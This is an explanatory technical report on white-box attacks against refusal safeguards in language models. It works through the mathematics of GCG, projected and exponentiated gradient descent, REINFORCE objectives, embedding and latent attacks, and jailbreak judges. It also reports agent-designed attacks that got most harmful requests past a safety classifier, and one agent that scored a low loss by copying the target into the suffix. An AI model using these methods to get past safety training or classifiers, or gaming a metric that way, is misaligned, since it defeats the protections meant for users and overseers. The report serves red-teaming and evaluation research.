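# How Well Refusal Safeguards in Language Models Withstand White-Box Gradient Attacks and Fine-Tuning

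## Refusal safeguards, attacker access and measures of success

A refusal safeguard is training that makes a language model decline harmful requests without removing its ability to answer them. Chat models from the large developers generally have one. Researchers test these safeguards by attacking them, and the strength of an attack depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. A chat user can only vary the wording of a request, while someone who has the model's files can calculate which change to the input, or to the model itself, will make a refusal less likely.

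### From a request to an answer

When a user sends the request "Explain how to pick the lock on my neighbour's door," a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta often used in this research, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers that represents the token from that point on.

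The vectors pass through 32 layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the vector, so that halfway through the network the vector at "door" carries something about the whole request and not just about doors. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token:

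$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Refusals are generated the same way as any other answer. Refusal training makes the tokens that open "I can't help with that" likely after the lock request, and the tokens that open a set of instructions unlikely.

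Everything between the embeddings and the logits is arithmetic with the model's weights, about eight billion numbers that training has set. The arithmetic is smooth enough for calculus to apply. Choose some answer $y$ to the input $x$, write $\theta$ for the weights, and define a loss:

$$L(x,\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss is small when the model gives $y$ a high probability. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Moving each number a small step in the direction opposite to its slope lowers the loss.

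Whoever computes a gradient chooses which numbers to treat as changeable. Ordinary training takes the gradient with respect to $\theta$, so the text stays fixed and the weights change. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the same loss with respect to the embeddings or hidden activations, to learn which change to the input would make $y$ more likely. Because tokens are discrete, the gradient usually points to a place in embedding space where there is no real token, and an attacker who needs text that can be typed has to convert the result back into real tokens.

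### What refusal training changes

A model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Refusals come later, usually in two steps. In supervised training, developers collect harmful requests paired with polite refusals and lower the loss $L$ on the refusals. In preference training, they collect two answers to the same request along with a label for the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to those labels and then adjusts the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and minimises

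$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, $p_0$ the model as it stood before this step, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the model may drift from $p_0$. For the lock request, $y^+$ is the refusal and $y^-$ the instructions. As Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, observe, procedures of this kind often leave a model with a refusal mechanism: it identifies a request as harmful and declines.

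Both objectives change which answer is probable after a certain kind of request, and neither contains a term for what the model knows. The same model is supposed to use that knowledge for legitimate requests, such as explaining pin tumblers to a locksmith's apprentice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once it is in the weights.

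Jailbreaks, which are prompts rewritten to get past refusals, provide a direct sign that the capability survives refusal training. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested 37 of them on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B, all of which refused the unmodified requests. Most of the jailbreaks did poorly, but an attacker who could pick the best one for each request would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a fully specific and convincing answer. These models are now old, but the conclusion that refusal training left the answers available doesn't depend on their age. Further training can also remove the refusals, often with very few examples.

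*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) separates refusal-based safeguards from ignorance-based ones, which are meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by filtering the pretraining data as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). An attacker who defeats a refusal gets whatever the model knows, but if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, the attacker has to supply it. Developers also put classifiers around a model to block harmful inputs and outputs. These can work well on a company's own servers, but anyone who runs a private copy of the model can leave them out.

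### What an attacker can reach

Most people have black-box access, meaning they send text to a model and read its replies through a chat window or an API (the interface other software uses to call a model). An attacker with this access can still automatically try thousands of phrasings, but each attempt returns only an answer.

Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the $p_i$ above, for at least the most likely tokens, and an evaluator may get the raw logits by arrangement. If a change of wording cuts the probability of a refusal from 99.9% to 97%, the model will almost certainly still refuse, but the attacker can see from these values that the change helped. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that log-probabilities can also reveal details of a model's architecture, such as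 the width of its hidden layers.

A paying customer may have access to a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on its own machines, and the customer then queries the result. The weights change, but the customer never sees them, and the company can screen the uploaded data. At least one large provider, OpenAI, is winding down this kind of access. In May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and its remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

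Another form of access is possession of the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this, and Casper and colleagues put the downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at over three million a month. The developer of a closed model also has its weights, as would a thief who copied them. External evaluators of closed frontier models mostly do not, and Charnock and colleagues describe them as often restricted to black-box queries.

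An attacker who holds the weights can do everything that weaker forms of access allow, and more. Log-probabilities can always be computed from weights, which is why *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks weight access as strictly stronger than log-probability access, which it ranks above queries alone. The attacker can also read every activation, compute any gradient, and retrain the model with no one watching. Retraining need not take large computing resources. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves an original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

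Sources define these levels of access somewhat differently. In this report, white-box access means the ability to read weights and activations and to compute gradients. Changing the weights is a further ability that comes with having a copy of them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts fine-tuning as part of white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as "grey-box" and reserve "white-box" for fine-tuning with a loss function of the evaluator's choosing. The 2024 paper also describes what it calls de facto white-box access, in which an outsider can run arbitrary computations on a model but can't copy its parameters. Such an outsider can compute gradients without having a copy of the weights, while an attacker who has downloaded the weights has both.

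### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that obtain the harmful behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for a behaviour $y$, an attack $g$ that produces test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and a target model $f$, as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer, cut off at $T$ tokens, and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The formula is trivial, and the difficulty is all in $c$ and in the choice of requests.

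HarmBench was an attempt to fix both. It has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, and uses a trained classifier as the judge for most of them. Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate classifiers on difficult cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal but then complies, or a random harmless paragraph. They also fixed $T$ at 512. Earlier papers had let it vary, and with the crude judges then in use, which searched for stock refusal phrases, answer length alone could change the ASR by up to 30%.

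Phrase-matching has a worse defect, since it counts every non-refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues looked into a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic broke GPT-4 43% of the time. When they tried to reproduce it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests and a judge (a language model with a rubric) that grades usefulness:

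$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

The StrongREJECT rubric marks whether a response is a refusal (1 or 0) and rates its specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. If the response is not a refusal, its score is the average of the two ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness therefore scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63. Compared with human labels for 1,361 responses, phrase-matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average on the same scale, while the StrongREJECT rubric and the HarmBench classifier were each off by about 0.01.

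But a judge that lacks the relevant expertise may not notice when a convincing answer is wrong. *Deep Ignorance* used a modified rubric under which the judge scores correctness, but this helps only as far as the judge knows the subject. The third measure is therefore a separate capability test, which checks whether the attacked model can still answer ordinary exam questions. The example below uses invented numbers for one model and 100 harmful requests.

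| | Requests not refused | Mean StrongREJECT score | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4 | 0.02 | 60% |
| Attack A | 93 | 0.80 | 58% |
| Attack B | 100 | 0.05 | 11% |
| Attack C | 98 | 0.82 | 18% |

Measured by non-refusals, B is the best attack, but it leaves the model producing gibberish. StrongREJECT detects that problem but misses the one with C, which leaves a model that gives fluent, detailed, confident answers but can no longer answer exam questions correctly, so its instructions are probably nonsense. Only A removes the safeguard while preserving the model's capabilities.

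Something like Attack C happened when Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, purely to maximise its StrongREJECT score. Its accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. Their main results therefore count only attacks after which the model keeps at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. The cutoff is a judgement call, and they concede that some attacks may succeed without preserving the model's capabilities. A model can presumably lose some general competence and still keep the specific knowledge an attacker wants.

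Attacks vary widely in how much they reduce a model's competence. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured accuracy losses of up to 91% on school-level mathematics under one prompt-based jailbreak, while a fine-tuning attack left the model's usefulness largely intact. It found no sign that more capable models lose less, but newer evidence suggests they do. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6.

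The judges remain a weak point. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 answers and the same rubric to eight language models, and the share they marked as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The low figures came from small models, which tended to label a harmful answer "evasive" if it was presented as fiction or history. On a second set of 900 answers, one of these small models marked none as compliant but still agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time, because most of the answers were plain refusals.

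Dedicated classifiers tend to err in the other direction, flagging harmless answers as harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with human majority votes on 596 answers. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that several widely used judges did barely better than chance on the outputs of attacks. However, people labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample excluded the easy refusals, on which nearly any judge does well. Still, the flagged answers are the ones that count towards an ASR, and in one comparison the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

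ASRs from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same judge on the same requests. Comparisons within a paper are more reliable, but they can still mislead if a defence changes the style of the model's answers. Some defences train a model to lapse into incoherent text when it begins a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test any of these defences, but it warns that judges may do even worse on such output.

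## How projected gradient descent searches for an attacking prompt

The gradient only describes how the loss changes near the current input, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the set of inputs the attacker may use, PGD projects the input back, which means moving it to the nearest point in that set. PGD was a standard attack on image classifiers well before it worked on chat models, and the image version is easier to follow.

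### From pixels to tokens

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "cat," and an attacker wants an image that looks the same to a person but gets a different label. Write $L$ for the classifier's loss on the correct label. The attacker wants this loss to rise, and each step is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\!\left[x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)})\right)\right]$$

The sign function keeps the direction of each slope and drops its size, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings every value back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value in the photograph. If $\alpha$ is 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 8, a pixel with brightness 120 on a scale from 0 to 255 goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 as long as its slope stays positive. The next step takes it to 130, and $\Pi$ returns it to 128. Enough of these steps can change the label,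 although no pixel ends up more than 8 from its original value.

With a chat model, the attacker instead picks a reply $y$ that signals compliance and takes gradient steps to lower the loss on it. The attacker usually appends a suffix to the request and can fill it with any tokens, since the change doesn't have to be invisible.

Projected gradient descent is harder to apply to text than to images because a pixel can change slightly, say from 120 to 122, but a token can't. Tokens 5,000 and 5,001 are next to each other in the vocabulary list but may have nothing else in common. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about $10^{102}$ possible 20-token suffixes, and no smooth path leads from one to another. *GhostPrompt* (2026), an attack on models that read both images and text, changes the image with ordinary projected gradient steps. For the text, it optimises a continuous approximation of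 the suffix and picks real tokens at the end.

To get slopes for text, an attacker writes each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's own number and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's usual embedding, so the model's output doesn't change. But the loss now has a slope for every entry, and therefore for every token that could stand at that position. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework that collects published attacks, divides the attacks that use these slopes into discrete search guided by gradients and continuous relaxation.

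### Discrete search and its cost

The best-known discrete search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. At each step, GCG computes the slopes and uses them to shortlist, for every position in the suffix, the tokens predicted to lower the loss most. It then makes several hundred copies of the suffix, swaps one token in each for a random choice from the shortlist, runs the model on every copy and keeps the copy with the lowest loss. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) describes AutoPrompt (2020) as one of the first frameworks of this kind.

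GCG has to run the copies because the slopes only estimate the effect of a swap. A slope describes the effect of shifting the one-hot vector very slightly towards another token, while a swap replaces the token completely. Running the copies takes up most of the time in each step. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, timed a GCG step on Llama 3 at about 1.3 seconds, with 0.1 seconds spent on the gradient and 1.2 seconds on choosing among 512 candidates. A whole attack of this type typically needs more than 100,000 calls to the model.

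Continuous relaxation drops the requirement that each vector contain a single 1. Its entries may take any values between 0 and 1 as long as they sum to 1. A vector with 0.6 at "key" and 0.4 at "lock" gives the model a blend of the two embeddings, which corresponds to no text but which the model can process like any other vector. Gradient steps can then change every position at once. The catch comes at the end, when the attacker needs real tokens. A blend that produces the desired reply may do nothing once "key" replaces it, and *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) describes this final conversion as a bottleneck that throws away precision built up during the search. (Embedding attacks skip the conversion, but they require an attacker who can feed vectors straight into the model.)

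Two earlier relaxations had this problem. The Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), from 2021, learns a probability distribution over tokens for each position. It draws samples with Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the tokens' scores and then applies a softmax. With the right setting, each sample is nearly one-hot, but the distribution need not settle on one token, so successive samples can disagree. PEZ, from 2023, rounds its vectors to the nearest real tokens before every run of the model and applies the resulting gradient to the unrounded vectors. Against chat models with refusal training, such gradient methods had almost no success compared with GCG.

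### One step of PGD on text

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, kept the relaxation and added tighter control over how much the vectors could blend tokens. Their attack stores one probability vector for each position in the suffix. For a vocabulary of only three tokens, A, B and C, the permitted vectors form a triangle whose corners are the real tokens and whose other points are blends of them. Mathematicians call this shape, and its equivalent for larger vocabularies, a simplex.

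Say the vector at one position is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the slopes there are (−3, −1, 2), and the step size is 0.1. A step downhill subtracts 0.1 times each slope:

$$(0.5,\,0.4,\,0.1) - 0.1\times(-3,\,-1,\,2) = (0.8,\,0.5,\,-0.1)$$

The result is no longer a set of probabilities. It sums to 1.2 and contains a negative number. The first projection finds the closest point on the simplex by subtracting the same threshold $\psi$ from every entry and replacing anything negative with zero:

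$$p_i = \max(s_i - \psi,\,0), \qquad \psi \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i p_i = 1$$

Keeping all three tokens would require $\psi = 0.2/3 \approx 0.067$, which would make C's entry negative, so the projection sets it to zero. The other two entries sum to 1.3, and subtracting the excess equally from both gives $\psi = 0.3/2 = 0.15$. The projected vector is (0.65, 0.35, 0).

A softmax would also have produced valid probabilities, but different ones, about (0.47, 0.34, 0.19). The blog post *On Implementing Projected Gradient Descent to Attack LLMs* notes that a softmax never outputs an exact zero, whereas the projection stays as close as possible to the result of the gradient step and can output exact zeros. This matters when the aim is to finish with a single token. On Falcon-7B-instruct, an open model from 2023 with a vocabulary of about 65,000, the projections left roughly 10 tokens with nonzero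 probability at each position.

The second projection limits how evenly the remaining probability is spread. Geisler and colleagues measure the spread with the Gini index, a form of entropy:

$$G(p) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

The index is 0 at the corners of the triangle and largest at the centre. For (0.65, 0.35, 0) it is 1 − 0.4225 − 0.1225 = 0.455. Suppose the attack currently allows at most 0.30.

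Let $n$ be the number of tokens still in play, here two, and let $c$ be the point that divides the probability equally among them, here (0.5, 0.5, 0). For any vector with these $n$ tokens,

$$\|p-c\|^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 - \frac{1}{n} = 1 - G(p) - \frac{1}{n}$$

A low index therefore means a large distance from $c$. The vectors that satisfy the limit $G^*$ are those at a distance of at least

$$R = \sqrt{1 - G^* - \tfrac{1}{n}}$$

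With a limit of 0.30, $R$ is $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.447. The vector (0.65, 0.35, 0) is 0.212 from the centre, so the projection moves it directly away from the centre until the distance is 0.447. The result is about (0.816, 0.184, 0), whose Gini index is 0.30.

The published pseudocode reverses this test. It returns a vector unchanged when its distance from the centre is *at most* $R$, so (0.65, 0.35, 0) would keep its index of 0.455. The 2025 paper prints the same inequality. The text of both papers describes the step as keeping the vectors close to one-hot, so the error is probably only in the printed algorithm.

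When three or more tokens remain, a single push can leave the index above the limit. Starting from (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) with the same limit of 0.30, the push makes the third entry negative. The attack then has to repeat the simplex projection, which gives about (0.543, 0.457, 0) and an index of 0.50. The push would reach 0.30 only on the next pass, with two tokens left. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that one application does not guarantee the requested entropy, and they rely on repetition to reach it. More sophisticated projections did no better in their tests.

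After the projections, the attack rounds the vector at each position to its most probable token (A in the example) and runs the model on the resulting real suffix to measure its loss. It saves the suffix if the loss is the lowest so far, and the final output is the best suffix found. The search continues from the unrounded vectors, so a poor rounding does not affect it. Many steps change the vectors without changing the rounded suffix. If the search stalls for too long, it restarts from the best suffix.

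The attack also relaxes the suffix's length. Each position $i$ gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and the attack adds $\log m_i$ to the scores that determine how much the model's layers attend to that position. When $m_i = 1$, this adds zero and the scores don't change. As $m_i$ approaches 0, $\log m_i$ approaches minus infinity and attention to the token falls toward zero. The gradient can therefore lengthen or shorten the suffix gradually.

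### How well it worked

Geisler and colleagues compared PGD with GCG and GBDA on 100 harmful requests. The main target was Vicuna 1.3 7B, an open chat model from 2023.

| Attack | Success rate at 60 seconds per request | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

PGD and GBDA run at almost the same speed, so the gap between them comes from the quality of the search. GCG is about as successful as PGD here but takes far fewer steps, each of which checks many candidates. Across the tests, which also included two Falcon models, PGD matched GCG's results in as little as a tenth of the computing time.

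The 87% success rate counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so it is an upper estimate of the share of useful answers. The 60 seconds per request is an average over a batch of 25 requests, which PGD attacked in parallel for 25 minutes. This average is fair for a tester with hundreds of requests, but someone with only one would see less of an advantage. The paper also describes extensive tuning for PGD and GBDA, using 50 of the requests on Vicuna, but none for GCG.

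When the researchers switched off parts of the method in ablations, they found that most of the gain over GBDA came from the basic relaxation. With neither the entropy projection nor variable length, the mean loss on the target reply was 0.092. Variable length lowered it to 0.085, and adding the entropy projection lowered it to 0.078. The standard errors were between 0.009 and 0.014, so neither refinement clearly made a difference on its own. All three losses correspond to a probability above 90% for the target reply.

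GCG and PGD are more evenly matched in later comparisons. In 2025, Geisler and colleagues tested both on 200 HarmBench requests and scored the results with the HarmBench classifier. PGD succeeded more often than GCG on Llama 3 8B (57% against 35%) but less often on the older Llama 2 7B (17% against 32%). The comparison wasn't exact, since PGD had 50 free tokens and GCG had 20. Still, a tester who tried only one attack would have got a misleading idea of which model was safer.

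### Removing the projection

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, found a way to stay on the simplex without the first projection. PGD adds and subtracts, which can produce negative numbers. Exponentiated gradient descent (EGD) multiplies:

$$p_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_i\,e^{-\eta g_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{-\eta g_j}}$$

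Here $g_i$ is the slope for token $i$ and $\eta$ is the step size. With the vector, slopes and step size from the earlier example, the three entries become 0.5 × 1.350, 0.4 × 1.105 and 0.1 × 0.819. Dividing each by their sum gives about (0.563, 0.369, 0.068). A positive number multiplied by an exponential stays positive, and the division makes the total 1, so the result is a valid probability vector.

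For the same reason, unlike PGD, which removed C, EGD never removes a token completely. The attack therefore needs another way to push each position towards a single token. Biswas and colleagues add a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the largest probability at each position, which is zero only when one token has all the weight. They also add an entropy term, though as printed it rewards spreading the weight out. With both terms, the largest probabilities rose markedly during the search.

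The paper proves that EGD converges to a critical point, where the loss is level, if the steps are small enough and the gradient changes smoothly. But the proof does not cover the version used in the experiments, which adjusted the steps with the Adam optimiser. It also applies only to the loss of the blended vectors, not to the loss after rounding.

In tests on 200 requests from four datasets, EGD had the highest success rate on all five target models, which were open models of about seven billion parameters. It beat GCG by between 2.5 and 10.5 percentage points and was much faster. The smallest margin amounts to five requests, and it reversed under a stricter threshold for harmfulness. EGD's lead over PGD reached 25.5 points, on Falcon, but Biswas and colleagues had to write their own version of PGD because the original code was not public. They also gave every attack the same number of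 steps, which may have been too few for PGD. EGD stops improving after a few hundred steps, while Geisler and colleagues ran PGD for 5,000 in 2025.

In a follow-up, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) optimised a single suffix for 50 requests at a time. On Vicuna, these shared suffixes succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 31.5% for suffixes made separately for each request. Shared suffixes did worse than separate ones on the other four models, with the largest drop on Falcon, from 50.5% to 25.5%.

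EGD's median loss on the target reply fell to almost zero within 200 steps on every model, yet only 20.5% of its attacks on Llama 2 succeeded. Some of the gap may come from rounding and some from the target reply itself.

### What a fixed reply measures

All the attacks so far minimise the loss on one reply, which the attacker chooses in advance. It is usually the opening of a compliant answer, a sentence that agrees to the request and restates it. Attackers choose such an opening because a model that has begun by agreeing will probably go on to comply. Some attacks rely heavily on this. For example, the original PGD implementation gives the first token of the reply five times the weight of the last.

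The loss therefore measures how likely the model is to begin with those particular words. In one example from Geisler and colleagues' 2025 paper, GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, an open model from Google. The model produced the opening but continued with something harmless. Other answers opened with a refusal and supplied the harmful content a few sentences later. A model may also have a way of complying that is nothing like the chosen reply, in which case the attack optimizes for phrasing the model wouldn't normally use.

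A lower loss therefore does not guarantee a stronger attack, and even a perfect optimiser could fail. A developer who relies on that failure as evidence will overestimate the model's robustness. A developer could also lower the measured success rate by training the model never to open with the standard phrases, without making harmful answers any harder to obtain.

Geisler and colleagues replace the fixed reply with an objective based on what the model actually generates. Let $r(y)$ be a judge's score between 0 and 1 for how harmful an answer is. The attack looks for the prompt $x$ that maximises the average score of the answers:

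$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(y)\big]$$

If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this average is simply the probability of a harmful answer. Its gradient is hard to compute directly, since it involves every answer the model could give. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, estimates it from a sample of $K$ answers:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j\Big)\,\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

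The term in brackets is each answer's score minus the average of the others' scores. For three answers scoring 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, this gives +0.75, −0.45 and −0.30. The attack changes the prompt to make the first answer more likely and the other two less likely, then samples again.

At the start, nearly every sampled answer is a refusal, and comparing refusals gives the attack no useful information. The sample therefore always includes the old fixed reply as a seed. It also contains the model's single most likely answer, one random answer and, once the search has found one, a harmful answer generated earlier. In one attack on Llama 3 8B, the random answer became harmful at step 7 and the most likely answer at step 17. After that, the fixed reply became less likely again, because the attack had found another harmful answer and the fixed reply was no longer necessary.

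The success rates on the 200 HarmBench requests were as follows:

| Model | GCG, fixed reply | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, fixed reply | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective helped in every case, though hardly at all for PGD on Llama 2. With GCG, the same judge guided and scored the attack, so some of the gain could come from suffixes that exploit the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues checked randomly chosen answers and saw no systematic problem. The PGD results are less open to this problem because a different HarmBench judge guided the search. PGD's gains were smaller than GCG's on four of the five models.

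Another experiment separated the effect of the objective from that of the gradient. GCG uses the gradient of its loss to shortlist swaps, then uses the loss itself to choose among them. When the researchers made the swaps at random and used REINFORCE only to choose among them, the attack still beat standard GCG on Llama 3 8B by a wide margin. Random swaps were worse than gradient-guided ones under either objective, so the gradient does help, but on this model the choice of objective mattered more.

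Each step is slower because the model has to generate answers and the judge has to evaluate them. In one set of runs, a GCG step took 9.4 times as long as before and a PGD step 33.3 times as long. Even so, the new attacks outperformed standard GCG on Llama 3 8B for most run lengths.

### Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

By 2026, AI agents had begun to improve the search methods. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of more than 30 published attacks and a script for testing new attacks on a fixed computing budget, and asked them to keep inventing better ones. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

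One task was to make a model output ten random tokens. This tests only the optimiser, since models aren't trained to favour or refuse such a reply. The researchers removed everything specific to jailbreaking from the published attacks, including PGD's extra weight on the first token. The average losses across five open models were 4.43 for GCG, 4.44 for PGD and about 11 for GBDA. After automated tuning, the best published method, a GCG variant, reached 2.51. The best agent-designed methods reached 1.85.

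Those winning methods are continuous relaxations that build on Adaptive Dense-to-Sparse Constrained Optimization (ADC), from 2024. ADC runs several blended suffixes in parallel and forces each one closer to real tokens as the model gets more of the target right. The agents combined it with a technique from the GCG family that weakens part of the gradient signal as it passes back through the network. The original ADC had done no better than PGD, at 4.47. On Llama 2 7B, however, plain PGD had a lower loss than any of the listed agent-designed methods.

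The new methods also worked on more realistic targets. Meta-SecAlign-70B is trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The best agent-designed attacks made it output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, even though the agents had developed those attacks on other models. The best tuned older method succeeded in 82% of cases. In a separate run, the agents attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Their best method, a discrete search derived from GCG, got 80% of 40 harmful requests past the classifier, compared with 48% for the best published attack.

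In both of these tests the attacker wanted one exact output, a particular word or a verdict of "safe," so a fixed target was the right objective. A refusal safeguard is a harder case because the attacker wants a long harmful answer and has to guess how it begins. A low loss also does not guarantee a strong attack. The suffix was longer than the ten target tokens, so one of the agents, GPT-5.5, started its search with the target already copied into the suffix. This method reached a loss of 0.04 on one test model, lower than any other agent's method, but it did worse than the tuned older attacks against Meta-SecAlign.

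## Attacks on embeddings and hidden activations

A text attack loses precision when it converts blended vectors into real tokens. An attacker who runs the model on their own machine can skip this conversion and feed the optimised vectors into the first layer, or change the activations in a later layer. The search then needs only ordinary gradient descent, without a simplex constraint or rounding.

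### Optimising vectors instead of tokens

Let $e$ be the embeddings of a request, $F$ the layers that process them, and $y$ the opening of a compliant reply. An embedding attack adds a free vector $\delta$ to the embeddings and solves

$$\min_\delta\; L\big(F(e+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss on $y$, as before. For the latent version, split the model at some layer $\ell$. The earlier layers $f_\ell$ turn the embeddings into hidden activations, the later layers $g_\ell$ turn those into an output, and the attacker changes the activations in between:

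$$\min_\delta\; L\big(g_\ell(f_\ell(e)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the two versions side by side, and they differ only in where the perturbation goes. (Their adversary raises the loss on the correct output instead of lowering it on a chosen harmful one.)

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, left the request's own embeddings alone and appended a few free vectors $v$ after them. They updated all of these at once:

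$$v^{(t+1)} = v^{(t)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_v L\right)$$

This step is the same as the image attack's, but with the sign reversed and no projection. They worried that changing the request's own vectors would cause overfitting and degrade the answer's text. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) changes those vectors and reports that the worry was unfounded.

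Schwinn and colleagues attacked four open models of about seven billion parameters. They checked answers repeatedly during the search and counted the attack as successful on a request if any answer contained no stock refusal phrase. By that generous measure, it succeeded on every request for every model, except in one configuration on Vicuna, where it reached 99.4%. The attack produced the target opening in nine steps on average and was about ten thousand times faster than comparable text attacks. The answers were fluent, but nobody checked whether they were correct.

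### Why the attack should nearly always work

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits of information. Specifying one embedding of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes 65,536 bits, as many as choosing about 3,900 tokens. Most of those bits probably make little difference to the output, but an attacker who can set embeddings directly still has far more freedom than one who can only type text.

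Every token string also corresponds to a point in embedding space. The lowest loss over all vectors therefore can't be higher than the lowest loss over all strings of the same length:

$$\min_{v\,\in\,\mathbb{R}^{n\times d}} L(v)\;\le\;\min_{v\,\in\,\text{strings of } n \text{ tokens}} L(v)$$

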